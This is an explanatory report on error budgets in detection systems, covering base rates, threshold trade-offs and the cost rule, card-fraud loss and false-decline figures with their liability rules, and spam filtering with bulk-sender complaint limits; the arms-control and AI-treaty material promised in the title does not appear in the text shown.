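# How much error commercial fraud and spam detection accepts, how much arms-control verification accepts, and what an AI treaty could accept

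## What is an error budget, and why must every detector have one?

An error budget is the rate of mistakes that the owners of a detection system agree in advance to accept. Card networks look for fraud, email providers for spam, and arms-control inspectors for signs that a state has exceeded its treaty limits. They all rely on evidence that innocent activity can also produce, so they all miss some violations and accuse some innocent parties. An agreement between states to limit AI development, for instance by capping the compute (processing capacity) a developer may use to train a model, would need monitoring with the same weakness, so its negotiators would have to decide how much error to accept.

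Engineers who run large online services use the term "error budget" for the amount of failure a service is allowed. *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of Google's handbook on reliability, describes how product managers set a quarterly target, such as answering 99.999% of requests. The remaining 0.001% is the budget, so a fault that loses 0.0002% of requests uses up a fifth of it. Developers may release new features as long as some budget remains. If failures use it up, releases stop while engineers make the system more reliable. Google does not aim for 100%, because each improvement in reliability may cost a hundred times as much as the previous one, and users often cannot notice the gain.

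Much of this also applies to detection, especially setting the figure before anything goes wrong. The main difference is that a detector makes two kinds of error, and lowering one usually raises the other.

### Two errors and one threshold

A miss, or false negative, is a violation that the system does not flag. A false alarm, or false positive, is a flag on innocent activity. The detection probability is the chance that the system flags a violation of a stated size within a stated time, and the chance of a miss is one minus that probability. The false-alarm probability is the chance that a check flags a party that is complying. The detection probability is a proportion of violations and the false-alarm probability is a proportion of innocent cases, so an investigator cannot work out from either figure alone how many flags are correct.

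Many detectors reduce the evidence to a score and flag every case above some threshold. Suppose innocent cases score 0 on average, violations score 3 on average, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The two curves overlap, so any threshold will miss some violations and flag some innocent cases. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses.

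| Threshold | Share of violations flagged | Share of innocent cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.7% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 84.1% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 0.13% |
| 4 | 15.9% | 0.003% |

Raising the threshold from 2 to 3 removes about 94% of the false alarms but increases the share of violations missed from about a sixth to half. When curves overlap like these, a detector can rule out misses only by flagging everything, and false alarms only by flagging nothing. Anyone who sets a threshold in between accepts some pair of error rates, even if they never write it down, and an explicit budget opens that choice to discussion.

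A better detector, with curves further apart, lowers both errors, but at any given level of accuracy the threshold is the only control. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of lie-detector screening for staff in US security agencies, explains this with a hypothetical example. In it, 10,000 employees, 20 of them serious security violators, take a test more accurate than any polygraph is likely to be in the field. A threshold strict enough to catch 16 of the 20 also marks about 1,600 of the 9,980 loyal employees as deceptive. The Council had only anecdotal evidence of how agencies set their thresholds, but several appeared to use a "friendly" threshold that almost everyone passes. Such a threshold misses most spies, so its value depends mainly on whether the prospect of a test deters people.

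### Rare violations

In the polygraph example, the wrongly accused outnumber the correctly accused by a hundred to one, even though the test is fairly accurate. This happens because the base rate, the share of checked cases that are real violations, is low. With 499 loyal employees for every violator, even a modest false-alarm probability produces many false alarms.

The same calculation recurs wherever violations are rare, so it is worth working through with round numbers. Take a system that checks 1,000,000 events, of which 100 are violations. It has a detection probability of 90% and a false-alarm probability of 0.1%. It flags 90 of the 100 violations. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,900 innocent events, which is about 1,000. Of some 1,090 flags, 90 are right, or about 8%. In general, if b is the base rate, d the detection probability and a the false-alarm probability, Bayes' theorem gives

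share of flags that are right = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × a).

By the same formula, cutting the false-alarm probability tenfold, to 0.01%, would raise the share of correct flags from 8% to 47%, while perfect detection would raise it only to 9%.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied this reasoning to software that searches computer logs for break-ins. Axelsson assumed a small installation with 1,000,000 log records a day and two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusive record would need a false-alarm probability of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be genuine. Axelsson worried mainly about the person who has to answer the alarms. He found no experiments on security staff, but studies of operators in power stations, mills and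 ships suggested to him that most would lose faith in a device well before half its alarms were false. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) reported that the field still had no clear understanding of what a "low" false-alarm rate means.

A detector with a good record in one setting may therefore be close to useless in another. The National Research Council compares two uses of the same polygraph test, set to catch half of all deceptive people. If investigators give it to criminal suspects, half of whom are guilty, someone who fails has an 81% chance of being deceptive. If an agency gives it to a workforce with one spy per thousand employees, the chance is 0.4%. Nobody knows the exact base rate in a screening programme, so an analyst can at best put rough bounds on it.

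Interpreting an unflagged event takes similar care. In the example of a million events, the detector misses 10 violations among roughly 999,000 unflagged events, or about 1 in 100,000. An unflagged event is therefore almost certainly innocent, but it was very probably innocent before the check too, when the chance of a violation was 1 in 10,000.

### When to act on a flag

A flag that is right 8% of the time can still justify action if a miss does enough harm. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, and Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, set out the rule for deciding. Let p be the probability, given all the evidence, that the violation is real. Let C_false be the cost of acting against an innocent party and C_miss the cost of letting a real violation pass, each measured as the extra cost over the correct decision. Acting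 then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, since the action is a mistake only if the party is innocent. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Acting is the cheaper course when

p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false,

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%. If the two errors are equally bad, it is 50%, and if a false alarm is 99 times as bad as a miss, it is 99%. Only the ratio matters, so a system's owners don't need to put a money value on either error if they can say how many times worse one is than the other. In the running example, acting on every flag makes sense if a miss is more than about 11 times as bad as a false alarm, since there are about 11 false flags for each true one. Elkan points out that a bank can rationally refuse a large card payment even when it is most likely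 legitimate.

The rule depends on accurate probabilities and costs. It assumes p is a true probability, but Ling and Sheng note that some classifiers cannot estimate probabilities accurately, even if they sort cases well. The costs are even harder to determine. The National Research Council treats weighing missed spies against ruined careers as a value judgment for elected officials or their designees, which science can inform but not settle.

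"Acting" can mean anything from requesting an explanation to making a public accusation. A request does little harm to an innocent party, so a low probability of a violation is enough to justify one, while a public accusation calls for a much higher probability. A second check can raise the probability. Suppose investigators re-examine the 1,090 flagged events with a new method that confirms 90% of real violations and wrongly confirms 1% of innocent cases, and whose errors are independent of the first method's. About 81 true flags and 10 false ones remain, so 89% of the remaining flags are right. The second check also misses nine real violations that the first had caught, which lowers overall detection from 90% to 81%.

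### Repeated checks

So far each case has faced one round of scrutiny. Monitoring usually goes on for years, and small false-alarm probabilities build up over that time. If a single check wrongly flags a complying party with probability a, it leaves that party alone with probability 1 − a. Over n independent checks, the chance of no false alarm at all is (1 − a)^n, and the chance of at least one is

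1 − (1 − a)^n.

With one check a month and a 1% chance of a false alarm per check, a party that never breaks the rules has an 11% chance of at least one false alarm in a year and a 70% chance in ten years. To keep the ten-year chance to 5%, the designers would have to cut the chance per check to about 0.04%.

Repetition helps detection in the same way. A monthly check with a 30% chance of noticing an ongoing violation has an 88% chance of noticing it at least once in six months. Both results depend on the checks being independent, and often they are not. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that states keep declared nuclear material in peaceful use. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) distinguishes random measurement errors, which shrink as inspectors repeat a measurement, from systematic errors, which do not. If a violator can fool the instrument, six visits with that instrument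 may be no more likely to detect the violation than one.

Because errors build up, the unit used for a false-alarm rate matters. Suppose the million events in the running example represent one year of monitoring. The same system then has a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per check, about 1,000 per year, and about 11 per violation caught. Doubling the number of checks doubles the yearly figure but doesn't change the rate per check. If violations become half as common, the number of false alarms per violation caught roughly doubles, even if the detector is unchanged.

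The number of false alarms depends on what counts as a check. In Axelsson's installation, a false-alarm probability of 1 in 100,000 produces ten false alarms a day if every log record counts as a check, but one a day if the software groups the records into events of ten. The term "false-alarm rate" is also ambiguous. Axelsson defines it as the share of innocent activity that triggers an alarm, but elsewhere in the same article he uses "50% false alarm rate" to mean that half of the alarms are false. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) warns that comparisons between intrusion detectors can mislead if they neglect the base rate.

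### What a budget has to state

A usable error budget therefore has to state four things: the size of violation that matters, the time allowed for finding it, the probability of detecting it within that time, and the false alarm rate, with its unit. One example of a performance target from the IAEA is the required probability of detecting, within a given period, the diversion of one "significant quantity" of nuclear material (roughly, enough that a bomb cannot be ruled out). That target covers the first three items, and a full budget would add a false alarm rate.

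For example, the parties to an agreement might ask for a 90% chance of flagging a breach within six months, and an average of no more than one false alarm in ten years against a party that complies. If the checks are monthly and independent, each must have at least about a 32% chance of detecting a breach and at most about a 0.8% chance of a false alarm. The scoring system described earlier could meet both requirements with a threshold of 2.4 if the breach is large enough to score 2 on average. A smaller breach that scores 1 on average would have only an 8% chance of detection at each check and about a 40% chance over the six months.

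## What losses and wrongly refused payments do card networks accept?

In the latest official statistics, card fraud costs 0.176% of spending on US debit cards and 0.033% on European cards. The same reports give no comparable rate for false declines, which are legitimate payments that a bank or merchant refuses because they look like fraud. Both fraud rates result from separate, mostly commercial decisions by banks, merchants and card networks, and no single body chose them.

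### One payment, from checkout to chargeback

In the US, debit card payments in which the merchant never handles the card, such as online purchases, average about $64. Before requesting payment, the merchant may run its own checks, such as comparing the billing address with the one on file. Its payment processor, the acquirer, then sends a request through a card network such as Visa to the issuer, the bank that supplied the card. Software at the network or the issuer calculates a risk score from the amount, the location, the type of merchant and the card's history. Within seconds the issuer approves the payment, declines it or challenges the buyer for further proof of identity, such as a texted code. European law requires a strict form of challenge, strong customer authentication, for most electronic payments unless an exemption applies.

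If the issuer approves a fraudulent payment, the cardholder may notice the charge days or weeks later and dispute it. The issuer then files a chargeback, a demand through the network to reverse the payment. McKenzie's *The optimal amount of fraud is non-zero* describes who pays for fraud on US credit cards. Regulation moves all but $50 of the loss from the cardholder to the issuer, and issuers almost always waive the $50. The issuer recovers the money from the acquirer, which recovers it from the merchant. The merchant has usually lost the goods as well, and treats the loss as a cost of business.

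The loss is not always passed on that far. Since October 2015, US shops without terminals that read chip cards have been liable for some of the fraud at their tills. In Europe, a payment provider that uses an exemption from strong authentication becomes liable for unauthorised payments.

### How much fraud gets through

The Federal Reserve's *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs*, published in December 2025, gives the newest US figures, based on a survey of 166 debit-card issuers with assets above $10 billion. Fraud losses on their cards rose from 7.8 basis points in 2011 to 17.6 in 2023. Merchants bore 49.9% of the losses, issuers 28.3% and cardholders 21.8%. Losses were far higher on prepaid cards than on other cards, at 312.6 basis points.

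Hayashi (2026), in *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States*, used the same data to separate payments in shops from payments online or by phone. She also separated dual-message networks, such as Visa and Mastercard, from single-message networks, such as Star and Pulse, which traditionally asked for a PIN. In shops, the fraud rate on non-prepaid debit cards was 14.2 basis points on dual-message networks and 5.1 on single-message networks. Online or by phone, the rate on both kinds of network was above the 19.2 basis points she calculated for Australian cards.

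European rates are much lower. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, put card fraud at 3.3 basis points of spending in 2024. The rate was 9.1 basis points for remote payments, mostly online, and 0.7 for payments in person. About one card payment in 6,500 was fraudulent. Users bore 38% of the losses, and payment providers and other parties bore the rest.

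The Nilson Report, a trade publication, put worldwide card fraud losses at $33.41 billion in 2024, down 1.2% from 2023 (*Issue 1298*, 2025). Its press release, *Global Card Fraud Losses at $33 Billion* (2026), put card volume at $51.92 trillion, so losses were 6.43 basis points of volume. The United States had 26% of the volume and 42% of the losses, which implies a loss rate of about 10 basis points there and about 5 elsewhere.

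| Payments | Year | Fraud, in basis points of value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US debit and prepaid cards, all channels | 2023 | 17.6 | Federal Reserve |
| US debit, in person, dual-message networks | 2023 | 14.2 | Hayashi |
| US debit, in person, single-message networks | 2023 | 5.1 | Hayashi |
| European cards, all channels | 2024 | 3.3 | EBA |
| European cards, remote | 2024 | 9.1 | EBA |
| European cards, in person | 2024 | 0.7 | EBA |
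| All cards worldwide | 2024 | 6.4 | Nilson Report |

These rates measure slightly different things. The Federal Reserve's figures exclude credit cards, while the Nilson Report includes cash withdrawals and counts losses to businesses but not to cardholders. But these differences are unlikely to explain the twentyfold gap between fraud in European shops and fraud on the main US debit networks.

None of these figures is a miss rate in the sense of the previous section, because none includes the fraud that issuers stopped. The loss rate depends on how much fraud criminals attempt as well as on how well issuers detect it. For example, fraud worth 10 basis points of spending gets through if criminals attempt 20 basis points and issuers stop half, or if criminals attempt 100 and issuers stop nine-tenths.

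### What the fraud figures leave out

False declines are harder to count than fraud. Suppose two issuers each receive a million payment requests, of which 2,000 are fraudulent, and each stops 1,000 of the frauds. One also refuses 1,000 legitimate payments, and the other refuses 10,000. Both would report that about 0.1% of the payments they approved were fraudulent, so their fraud rates would not show the difference in false declines.

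Official surveys don't show how many payments are wrongly refused. The Federal Reserve asks issuers about transactions, costs, fraud losses and fee revenue, and European providers report their payments, fraud and losses. One reason may be that issuers don't know the number themselves. In the May 2026 preprint *Fraud Type Decomposition and the Observation-Mechanism Taxonomy*, Dhama points out that a declined payment produces no label, meaning no later record of whether it was fraudulent. A cardholder can dispute a payment only if it went through.

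An issuer could measure its false declines directly by approving a random sample of the payments its software would refuse, then waiting for disputes. If 2,000 out of 10,000 such payments of $64 each turned out to be fraudulent, the issuer would learn that four out of five refusals were mistaken, but it would have let through $128,000 of fraud.

Without a test like this, anyone estimating the cost of false declines has to assume what share of the refused payments were legitimate and what share of those sales the merchant lost, since a refused customer may use another card. If half of $100 million in refused payments were legitimate and merchants lost 30% of those sales, the loss is $15 million. If 80% were legitimate and merchants lost all of those sales, the loss is $80 million. Companies that sell fraud screening benefit from a high estimate, so a reader needs to know who commissioned a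 figure and which assumptions it rests on.

Even for payments that went through, the record is incomplete. According to Dhama, cardholders do not report every fraud, chargebacks can take months to arrive, and some disputes are false because the cardholder made the purchase and wants the money back anyway. In one illustration with assumed numbers, issuers approve 60% of payments with stolen card details, victims report 75% of the approved frauds, and 85% of the resulting chargebacks arrive within 60 days. Only 38% of attempted frauds would then produce a chargeback that labels them as fraud in that time. Among approved frauds, the share is 64%, so an analyst who estimated the fraud rate from these labels alone would have to raise the estimate by more than half.

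Some frauds produce no label until the money is gone. A criminal may open an account under an invented identity, make ordinary purchases for months to build up a credit limit, then spend the full amount and disappear. Until that last step there is no victim and nothing to report. Dhama proves, within his model, that software which examines one account at a time can do no better than chance during this phase, so an issuer has to look for links between accounts. The proof assumes that such an account looks just like an honest one, and real criminals may be less careful. US debit issuers have data from about 100 billion payments a year across the industry, but they still learn about their own errors late and only in part.

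### Why the accepted level is above zero

McKenzie likens a head of fraud who aims for zero fraud to a head of marketing who aims to spend nothing. A shop could stop most fraud by requiring every customer to come in and shake hands, because criminals abroad couldn't turn up, but it would lose every customer who lives too far away. He notes that removing fields from a checkout form almost always raises the share of visitors who complete a purchase, so a merchant that asks for a billing address also gives up some sales in return for less fraud.

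As screening gets stricter, stopping one more fraud means wrongly refusing more legitimate payments. The scoring system from the previous section, in which innocent cases score 0 on average and violations score 3, shows how quickly that number can rise. We can apply it to a million payment requests that include 2,000 frauds, and lower the threshold for refusal one step at a time.

| Threshold lowered | Extra frauds stopped | Extra legitimate payments refused | Legitimate payments refused per extra fraud stopped |
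|---|---|---|---|
| From 4 to 3 | 683 | 1,300 | 2 |
| From 3 to 2 | 683 | 21,400 | 31 |
| From 2 to 1 | 272 | 135,600 | 500 |

Few merchants would turn away 500 customers to stop one thief. Where a merchant should stop depends on its profit margin, and the cost rule from the previous section gives a simple answer. Let P be the price and m the margin as a share of the price. Refusing a legitimate order costs the merchant its profit, m × P. Accepting a fraudulent order costs it the goods, (1 − m) × P. The merchant should therefore refuse when the probability of fraud is above

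m × P / (m × P + (1 − m) × P) = m.

A software company with a 90% margin should refuse an order only if it is more than 90% likely to be fraudulent, while a seller of games consoles with a 10% margin should refuse one that is more than 10% likely to be. Dispute fees lower these thresholds, and the risk that a refused customer never returns raises them. McKenzie reports that in practice, sellers of software, games and streaming, whose margins often exceed 90%, put completed sales ahead of fraud control, while sellers of Apple hardware or consoles, which thieves can easily resell, screen many more orders. These sellers may hold a first order until someone has spoken to the buyer.

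Cooper and Zywicki (2017), in *A Chip Off the Old Block or a New Direction*, argue that a card network as a whole should not aim for zero fraud, because wrong refusals, delays and equipment costs are "friction" that makes cards less useful. Their main example is the US move to chip cards, which cost about $2 each to make, compared with pennies for magnetic-stripe cards, and required terminals at roughly $500 to $1,000 each. They argue that the best level of security depends on local conditions, including how cheap and reliable telecommunications are, and that the United States was therefore right to adopt chips later than Europe.

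Later data complicate that account. Hayashi reports that between 2015 and 2021 the counterfeit-card fraud rate fell on single-message networks but not on dual-message ones, although chips were supposed to prevent counterfeiting. Europe's fraud rate in shops is 0.7 basis points, so a large card system can work with much less fraud than US debit cards have. Technical limits alone therefore cannot explain the US level. That level may still not be too high, since a country may prefer to spend less on prevention and lose more to thieves.

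The industry expects fraud to continue. The Nilson Report projects losses of $41.06 billion in 2030. It also projects that card volume will grow faster than losses, so the loss rate would fall from today's level to about 5.8 basis points.

### How networks and regulators enforce a ceiling

If each merchant could choose any level of fraud, those with high margins might accept so much that cardholders and issuers lost confidence in the network. Visa sets an upper limit through its Acquirer Monitoring Program, which replaced its earlier fraud and dispute programmes in April 2025. According to PayPal's *Fall 2025 Release Guide* (2025), the programme divides the total number of reported frauds and disputes by the number of settled payments.

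*What are the thresholds for disputes and fraud*, by the payment company Checkout.com, lists Visa's limits on the ratio of frauds and disputes to payments. From January 2026, an acquirer was "above standard" at 0.50% and "excessive" at 0.70%. A merchant was excessive at 2.20%, which Visa lowered to 1.50% in most regions on 1 April 2026. Outside the Middle East and North Africa, the merchant limit applies only above 1,500 frauds and disputes, so a merchant with 50,000 payments in the period could reach 3% before the limit applied. PayPal lists a charge of $4 per case for above-standard acquirers, starting in January 2026. These percentages come from the April 2026 schedule. Checkout.com's *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)* explains that Visa has since changed how it calculates the ratios, raised the thresholds that trigger fees and reduced the fees.

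These limits are far above normal fraud rates. In 2023, 0.12% of payments on US dual-message debit networks were fraudulent, less than a tenth of the 1.50% limit for merchants, though Visa's ratio also includes disputes. The programme therefore identifies merchants and acquirers with unusually bad records and lets most businesses choose their own level of fraud below the limit.

A separate test covers criminals who try long runs of card numbers to find ones that work. Visa (2025) limits these suspect attempts to 20% of a merchant's authorisation requests, and applies the limit only when there are at least 300,000 of them. It counts attempts whether issuers approved or declined them. Neither test counts legitimate payments that a merchant or issuer refused. A merchant close to its fraud limit can get back under it by refusing more orders, and the programme has no penalty for refusing too many.

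European rules make the trade-off between fraud and convenience more explicit. Payment providers with low fraud rates may skip strong authentication for remote payments of up to €500 that their software rates as low-risk. Google's error budget is similar, in that it lets teams release new features if their service is reliable enough. In 2024, providers used the exemption for about 29% of the remote card payments made without strong authentication. Fraud on the exempted payments was 8 to 9 basis points, close to the 9.1 basis points for all remote card payments.

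The EBA also found that, within Europe, card payments without strong authentication had about twice the fraud rate of those with it. Providers choose many of the payments they exempt, so the difference is not a reliable measure of how much fraud authentication prevents. It still suggests that European regulators accept some extra fraud to keep payments quick.

### Who sets the level and who pays for it

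The argument for accepting some fraud is weaker when the party that sets the level does not bear the losses, as is often the case. McKenzie, who defends the argument in general, concedes that some businesses "spend other people's risk budgets" and gives identity theft as an example. In the United States, a merchant trade coalition objects that merchants pay for a growing share of debit-card fraud compared with the issuing banks, according to a statement reported by Payments Dive.

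The Federal Reserve's figures support the merchants' claim about the trend. Multiplying each party's share of losses by the overall loss rate gives that party's losses as a fraction of spending.

| Bearer | 2011, basis points | 2023, basis points |
|---|---|---|
| Issuers | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| Merchants | 3.0 | 8.8 |
| Cardholders | about 0.1 | 3.8 |

Total losses more than doubled, but issuers' losses per dollar of spending barely changed, and merchants and cardholders bore nearly all of the increase. Issuers, who make the final decision to approve a payment, have therefore had limited financial reason to become stricter. The growth of online shopping, where merchants usually bear the losses, probably explains part of the shift, so these figures alone cannot show that issuers became careless.

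An issuer's incentive to refuse a payment depends heavily on who bears the fraud loss. On dual-message networks, issuers subject to the federal fee cap received an average fee of $0.22 per debit payment in 2023. If an issuer had to absorb the whole loss on a fraudulent $64 payment, then under the cost rule it would refuse the payment at any probability of fraud above 0.22 / (0.22 + 64), or about 0.3%. If it could pass the whole loss to the merchant, the fee alone would be a reason to approve almost any payment. Issuers also have to consider the cost of handling disputes and the risk that an annoyed customer switches banks.

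The fee cap includes an allowance for fraud. It lets large issuers charge $0.21 plus 5 basis points of the payment, before a small adjustment for fraud prevention. The Federal Reserve (2023) explained in a proposal to revise the cap that it had based the 5 basis points on issuers' fraud losses. Issuers' average losses in 2023 were also about 5 basis points, so merchants were in effect paying for much of the issuers' share of fraud as well as their own.

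Defenders of the system reply that liability rules can put the cost of fraud on whoever can prevent it most cheaply. Cooper and Zywicki point to the US switch to chip cards. The networks made shops without a chip terminal liable for more of the fraud but did not require them to buy one, so each merchant could compare the price of a terminal with its own expected losses. A café with little fraud could reasonably keep its old machine, while an electronics shop would probably upgrade.

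That reply assumes, as Cooper and Zywicki acknowledge, that a network will choose roughly the mix of precautions that is best for all its users. Merchants including Home Depot and Kroger disputed this in court, suing the networks for refusing to let chip-based debit payments run over PIN networks. Cooper and Zywicki regard the merchants' campaign for PINs as an attempt to move customers to a cheaper kind of payment. That may be right, but merchants with a commercial motive can still have a valid complaint about who pays for fraud.

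Cardholders are in a weaker position than merchants because they choose neither the threshold nor the terminal. European law makes providers liable when they skip strong authentication, yet users' share of card losses in 2024 ranged from 12% in some countries to more than 87% in others. The EBA suggests that this may be partly because national authorities and providers differ in how strictly they interpret "authorisation" and "gross negligence", the terms that decide whether a user gets a refund. Where users bear most of the losses, providers save little by preventing fraud, so the level of fraud they accept is poor evidence of what their customers would choose.

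## How much spam and lost mail do email providers accept?

Google claims that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, and in 2015 it said that less than 0.05% of wanted mail ended up in the spam folder by mistake. Independent testers publish similar figures for some other filters, but apparently not for Gmail. At a large provider, even these rates mean that a great deal of wanted mail goes to the spam folder. Providers can accept that mainly because recipients can still find it there.

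### From the inbox to outright rejection

A mail filter can do more than let a message in or keep it out.

| Response | What the recipient sees | How a mistake comes to light |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver | The message, in the inbox | The recipient reports it as spam |
| Warn | The message, with a caution about a link or attachment | The recipient recognises the sender and ignores the caution |
| Delay | The message, but late | The provider delivers it after further checks, or the sender's server tries again |
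| Junk folder | The message, in a separate folder | The recipient looks in the folder |
| Reject | Nothing | The sender receives an error notice |

A delay does very little harm to an innocent sender. When Gmail began to hold suspicious messages briefly for closer analysis, this affected fewer than 0.05% of all messages, according to SPAMfighter's *Google Says Gmail Now Blocks 99.9% of Phishing and Spam Emails*. Putting a legitimate message in the junk folder does somewhat more harm, but the recipient can undo the mistake with a click. The recipient cannot recover a rejected message because it never arrives, and Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines* forbids the sender to retransmit a message to the same recipient after a permanent rejection.

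The rule for acting on a flag shows how much more certain a provider should be before it rejects a message than before it sends the message to the junk folder. Suppose a spam message does 1 unit of harm in the inbox, 0.1 in the junk folder (someone may still open it) and none if the provider rejects it. A wanted message does no harm in the inbox, 5 units in the junk folder and 200 if the provider rejects it. The junk folder is then better than the inbox when the message is more than about 85% likely to be spam, and rejection is better than the junk folder only above 99.95%.

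One advantage of rejecting a message is that the sender finds out. A message in the junk folder looks to the sender like a successful delivery, so if the recipient never checks the folder, neither side knows the message was missed. Since May 2025, Microsoft has required anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Outlook.com users to pass authentication checks, which confirm that a message comes from the domain it names. Microsoft first sends mail that fails to the junk folder, and may reject it if the sender does not fix the problem.

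### What providers claim and what testers find

The 99.9% figure appears on Google's current product page, *Email that keeps your private information safe*, along with a claim that Gmail blocks nearly 10 million spam messages a minute, or about 14 billion a day. An earlier report, Dark Reading's *Google Blocks 231B Spam, Phishing Emails in Past 2 Weeks*, gave a similar daily average of 15 billion. If those 15 billion were 99.9% of all unwanted messages, about 15 million a day got through.

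The figure for wanted mail is much older, and Google does not seem to have published a newer one. Van Allen (2015), in *Gmail Spam Filter Getting Smarter, Now Blocks 99.9% of Spam*, reported it from a Google blog post, along with a claim that spam made up less than 0.1% of the average Gmail inbox. Microsoft gives senders no error rate for its filter and tells them only that "No spam filter is perfect", in the *Frequently Asked Questions* about its data service for senders.

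Google's figures are all self-reported, and a provider has trouble measuring its false alarms even if it wants to. It learns of one when a user moves a message out of the junk folder, but not when the user never looks there. A provider that counted only the messages users moved would underestimate its errors. Card issuers have a similar problem, since they learn little about the payments they wrongly refuse.

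Virus Bulletin, a company that tests security products, regularly compares email filters using streams of wanted and unwanted mail. In its *VBSpam email security comparative review* (December 2025), Bitdefender's filter caught 99.992% of spam and flagged no wanted mail. Coro's caught 99.758% of spam and flagged 0.38% of wanted mail, more than seven times the rate Google had claimed ten years earlier. In Virus Bulletin's June 2026 results, Bitdefender's filter again flagged no wanted mail and caught 99.982% of spam.

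These results show that error rates as low as those Google claims are achievable, at least in a test, but they do not confirm Google's claims. The seven full products that earned awards from Virus Bulletin in March 2026 did not include Gmail, Yahoo Mail or Outlook.com. The published results may also make the industry look better than it is, since *VBSpam email security comparative review* (Răileanu and Luca, 2026) notes that half of the products in the June 2026 round took part privately. A score of zero false alarms is also weaker evidence when the sample is small. A tester would need about 6,000 wanted messages without a single error to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.05%.

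Virus Bulletin's final score penalizes false alarms more heavily than missed spam. *VBSpam comparative review September 2015* (2015) defines the score as the percentage of spam caught minus five times the percentage of wanted mail flagged, with a wanted newsletter counting a fifth as much as other wanted mail. Under that formula, Coro's false alarms in December 2025 would lower its score by about 1.9 points and its missed spam by about 0.24, so a buyer who shared the tester's priorities would care far more about the false alarms.

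### Half a million misfiled messages a day

A provider that handles 1 billion wanted messages a day with a false-alarm probability of 0.05% would misfile 500,000 a day, or more than 180 million a year. Few users would notice. Someone who receives 20 wanted messages a day would lose three or four a year, including some newsletters or receipts they would not have read anyway.

Users also avoid a lot of spam in exchange for a few misfiled messages. Neowin's *Google launches new Gmail security measures to fight spam and phishing* put spam at 50 to 70% of the messages Gmail received at the time. If the provider in the example receives as much spam as wanted mail and blocks 99.9% of it, it stops about 2,000 spam messages for every wanted message it misfiles. Deleting those by hand, at two seconds each, would take a user more than an hour. Most people would probably accept one misfiled message,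 which they may be able to recover, to save that hour.

This trade-off is possible because so much email is spam. In the example, about 99.95% of the messages the filter flags are spam. If only one message in 10,000 were spam, the same rate as violations in the earlier example of a million events, only one in six flagged messages would be spam. Users would then find mostly wanted mail in their junk folders and soon turn the filter off.

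The same ratio makes the junk folder a weaker safeguard. If all the blocked spam went there, a user would have to look through about 2,000 messages to find one legitimate message. The folder is shorter in practice because providers reject some spam outright, but users have less reason to check it as the filter improves. As a result, many users will never recover legitimate mail that was wrongly filtered, even though most of it is recoverable in principle.

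### Complaint limits for bulk senders

Providers also set limits on senders. When a user marks a message as spam, the provider records a complaint against the sender. The sender's complaint rate is complaints divided by messages delivered. Google and Yahoo each publish the maximum rate they accept.

| Provider | Recommended rate | Ceiling | What happens above the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Below 0.1% | 0.3% | Fewer messages reach the inbox, and Google stops helping with delivery problems |
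| Yahoo | Below 0.1% | 0.3% | Yahoo may send mail to the spam folder or block it |
| Microsoft | Below 0.3% | None published | Microsoft may block senders over complaints, at a rate it does not disclose |

Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* applies these limits to anyone who sends close to 5,000 messages or more to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours. Anyone who does so once is permanently classed as a bulk sender. For a mailing of 100,000 messages, the recommended rate allows fewer than 100 complaints, and the ceiling allows fewer than 300. Google calculates the rate daily, and a sender who exceeds 0.3% must stay below it for seven consecutive days before Google will help again. In November 2025 Google began enforcing its sender rules more strictly, with temporary and permanent rejections. Its Postmaster Tools, which show senders how their mail is performing, now display a warning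 above 0.1%, according to emailexpert's *Mailbox Providers*.

The 0.3% limit appears in Yahoo's *Sender Requirements & Recommendations*. Clea Moore, a product manager at Yahoo Mail, said in Twilio's *Ask the Expert* that 0.1% is a guideline for good practice and 0.3% is the threshold for enforcement. Microsoft calls a rate below 0.3% "a good bar to shoot for" and reports that more than 30% of the internet addresses that send mail to Outlook.com meet it. The French providers Orange, SFR and La Poste set a higher limit of 1%, according to Mindbaz's *Microsoft announces new guidelines for email senders* (2024).

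These limits set how much error providers tolerate before they penalize a sender. A bulk sender may draw spam complaints from up to three recipients in a thousand before the provider becomes less willing to deliver its mail. The complaint rate differs from the filter's miss rate because some users delete spam without reporting it, and others report newsletters they once signed up for. Filtering also lowers the number of complaints, as Microsoft points out, because people rarely complain about messages they have not seen.

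Yahoo corrects for this by counting only mail that reached the inbox. Suppose a sender delivers 10,000 messages, 6,000 go to the spam folder, and 12 people complain. The sender may calculate a complaint rate of 0.12%, but Yahoo divides by the 4,000 messages in the inbox and gets 0.3%.

Like Visa's limits on fraud and disputes, Google's and Yahoo's limits on spam complaints cover only one kind of error. Neither company publishes a limit on how much wanted mail it may misfile as spam.

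### Senders and recipients who cannot absorb the errors

A daily limit on complaint rates is harder on small bulk senders than on large ones. Suppose a company mails 5,000 Gmail users a day and an average of 10 complain, a rate of 0.2%. If complaints are independent, chance will bring the count to 15 or more, and the rate to the 0.3% limit or above, on about 8% of days. The company would have about a 54% chance of staying below the limit for seven days in a row. A company with the same average rate and 500,000 recipients a day would almost never reach the limit by chance.

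A sender can also get a bad record through someone else's actions. Yahoo's *FAQs* state that messages forged in a sender's name count towards its thresholds, and advise the sender to publish a policy under which providers reject or quarantine them. Microsoft reports complaints by internet address, so companies that share a mail server also share its complaints. Technical trouble at the provider can also cause mail to be rejected. Microsoft has warned senders of an issue that might temporarily cause it to reject mail from certain addresses at higher rates.

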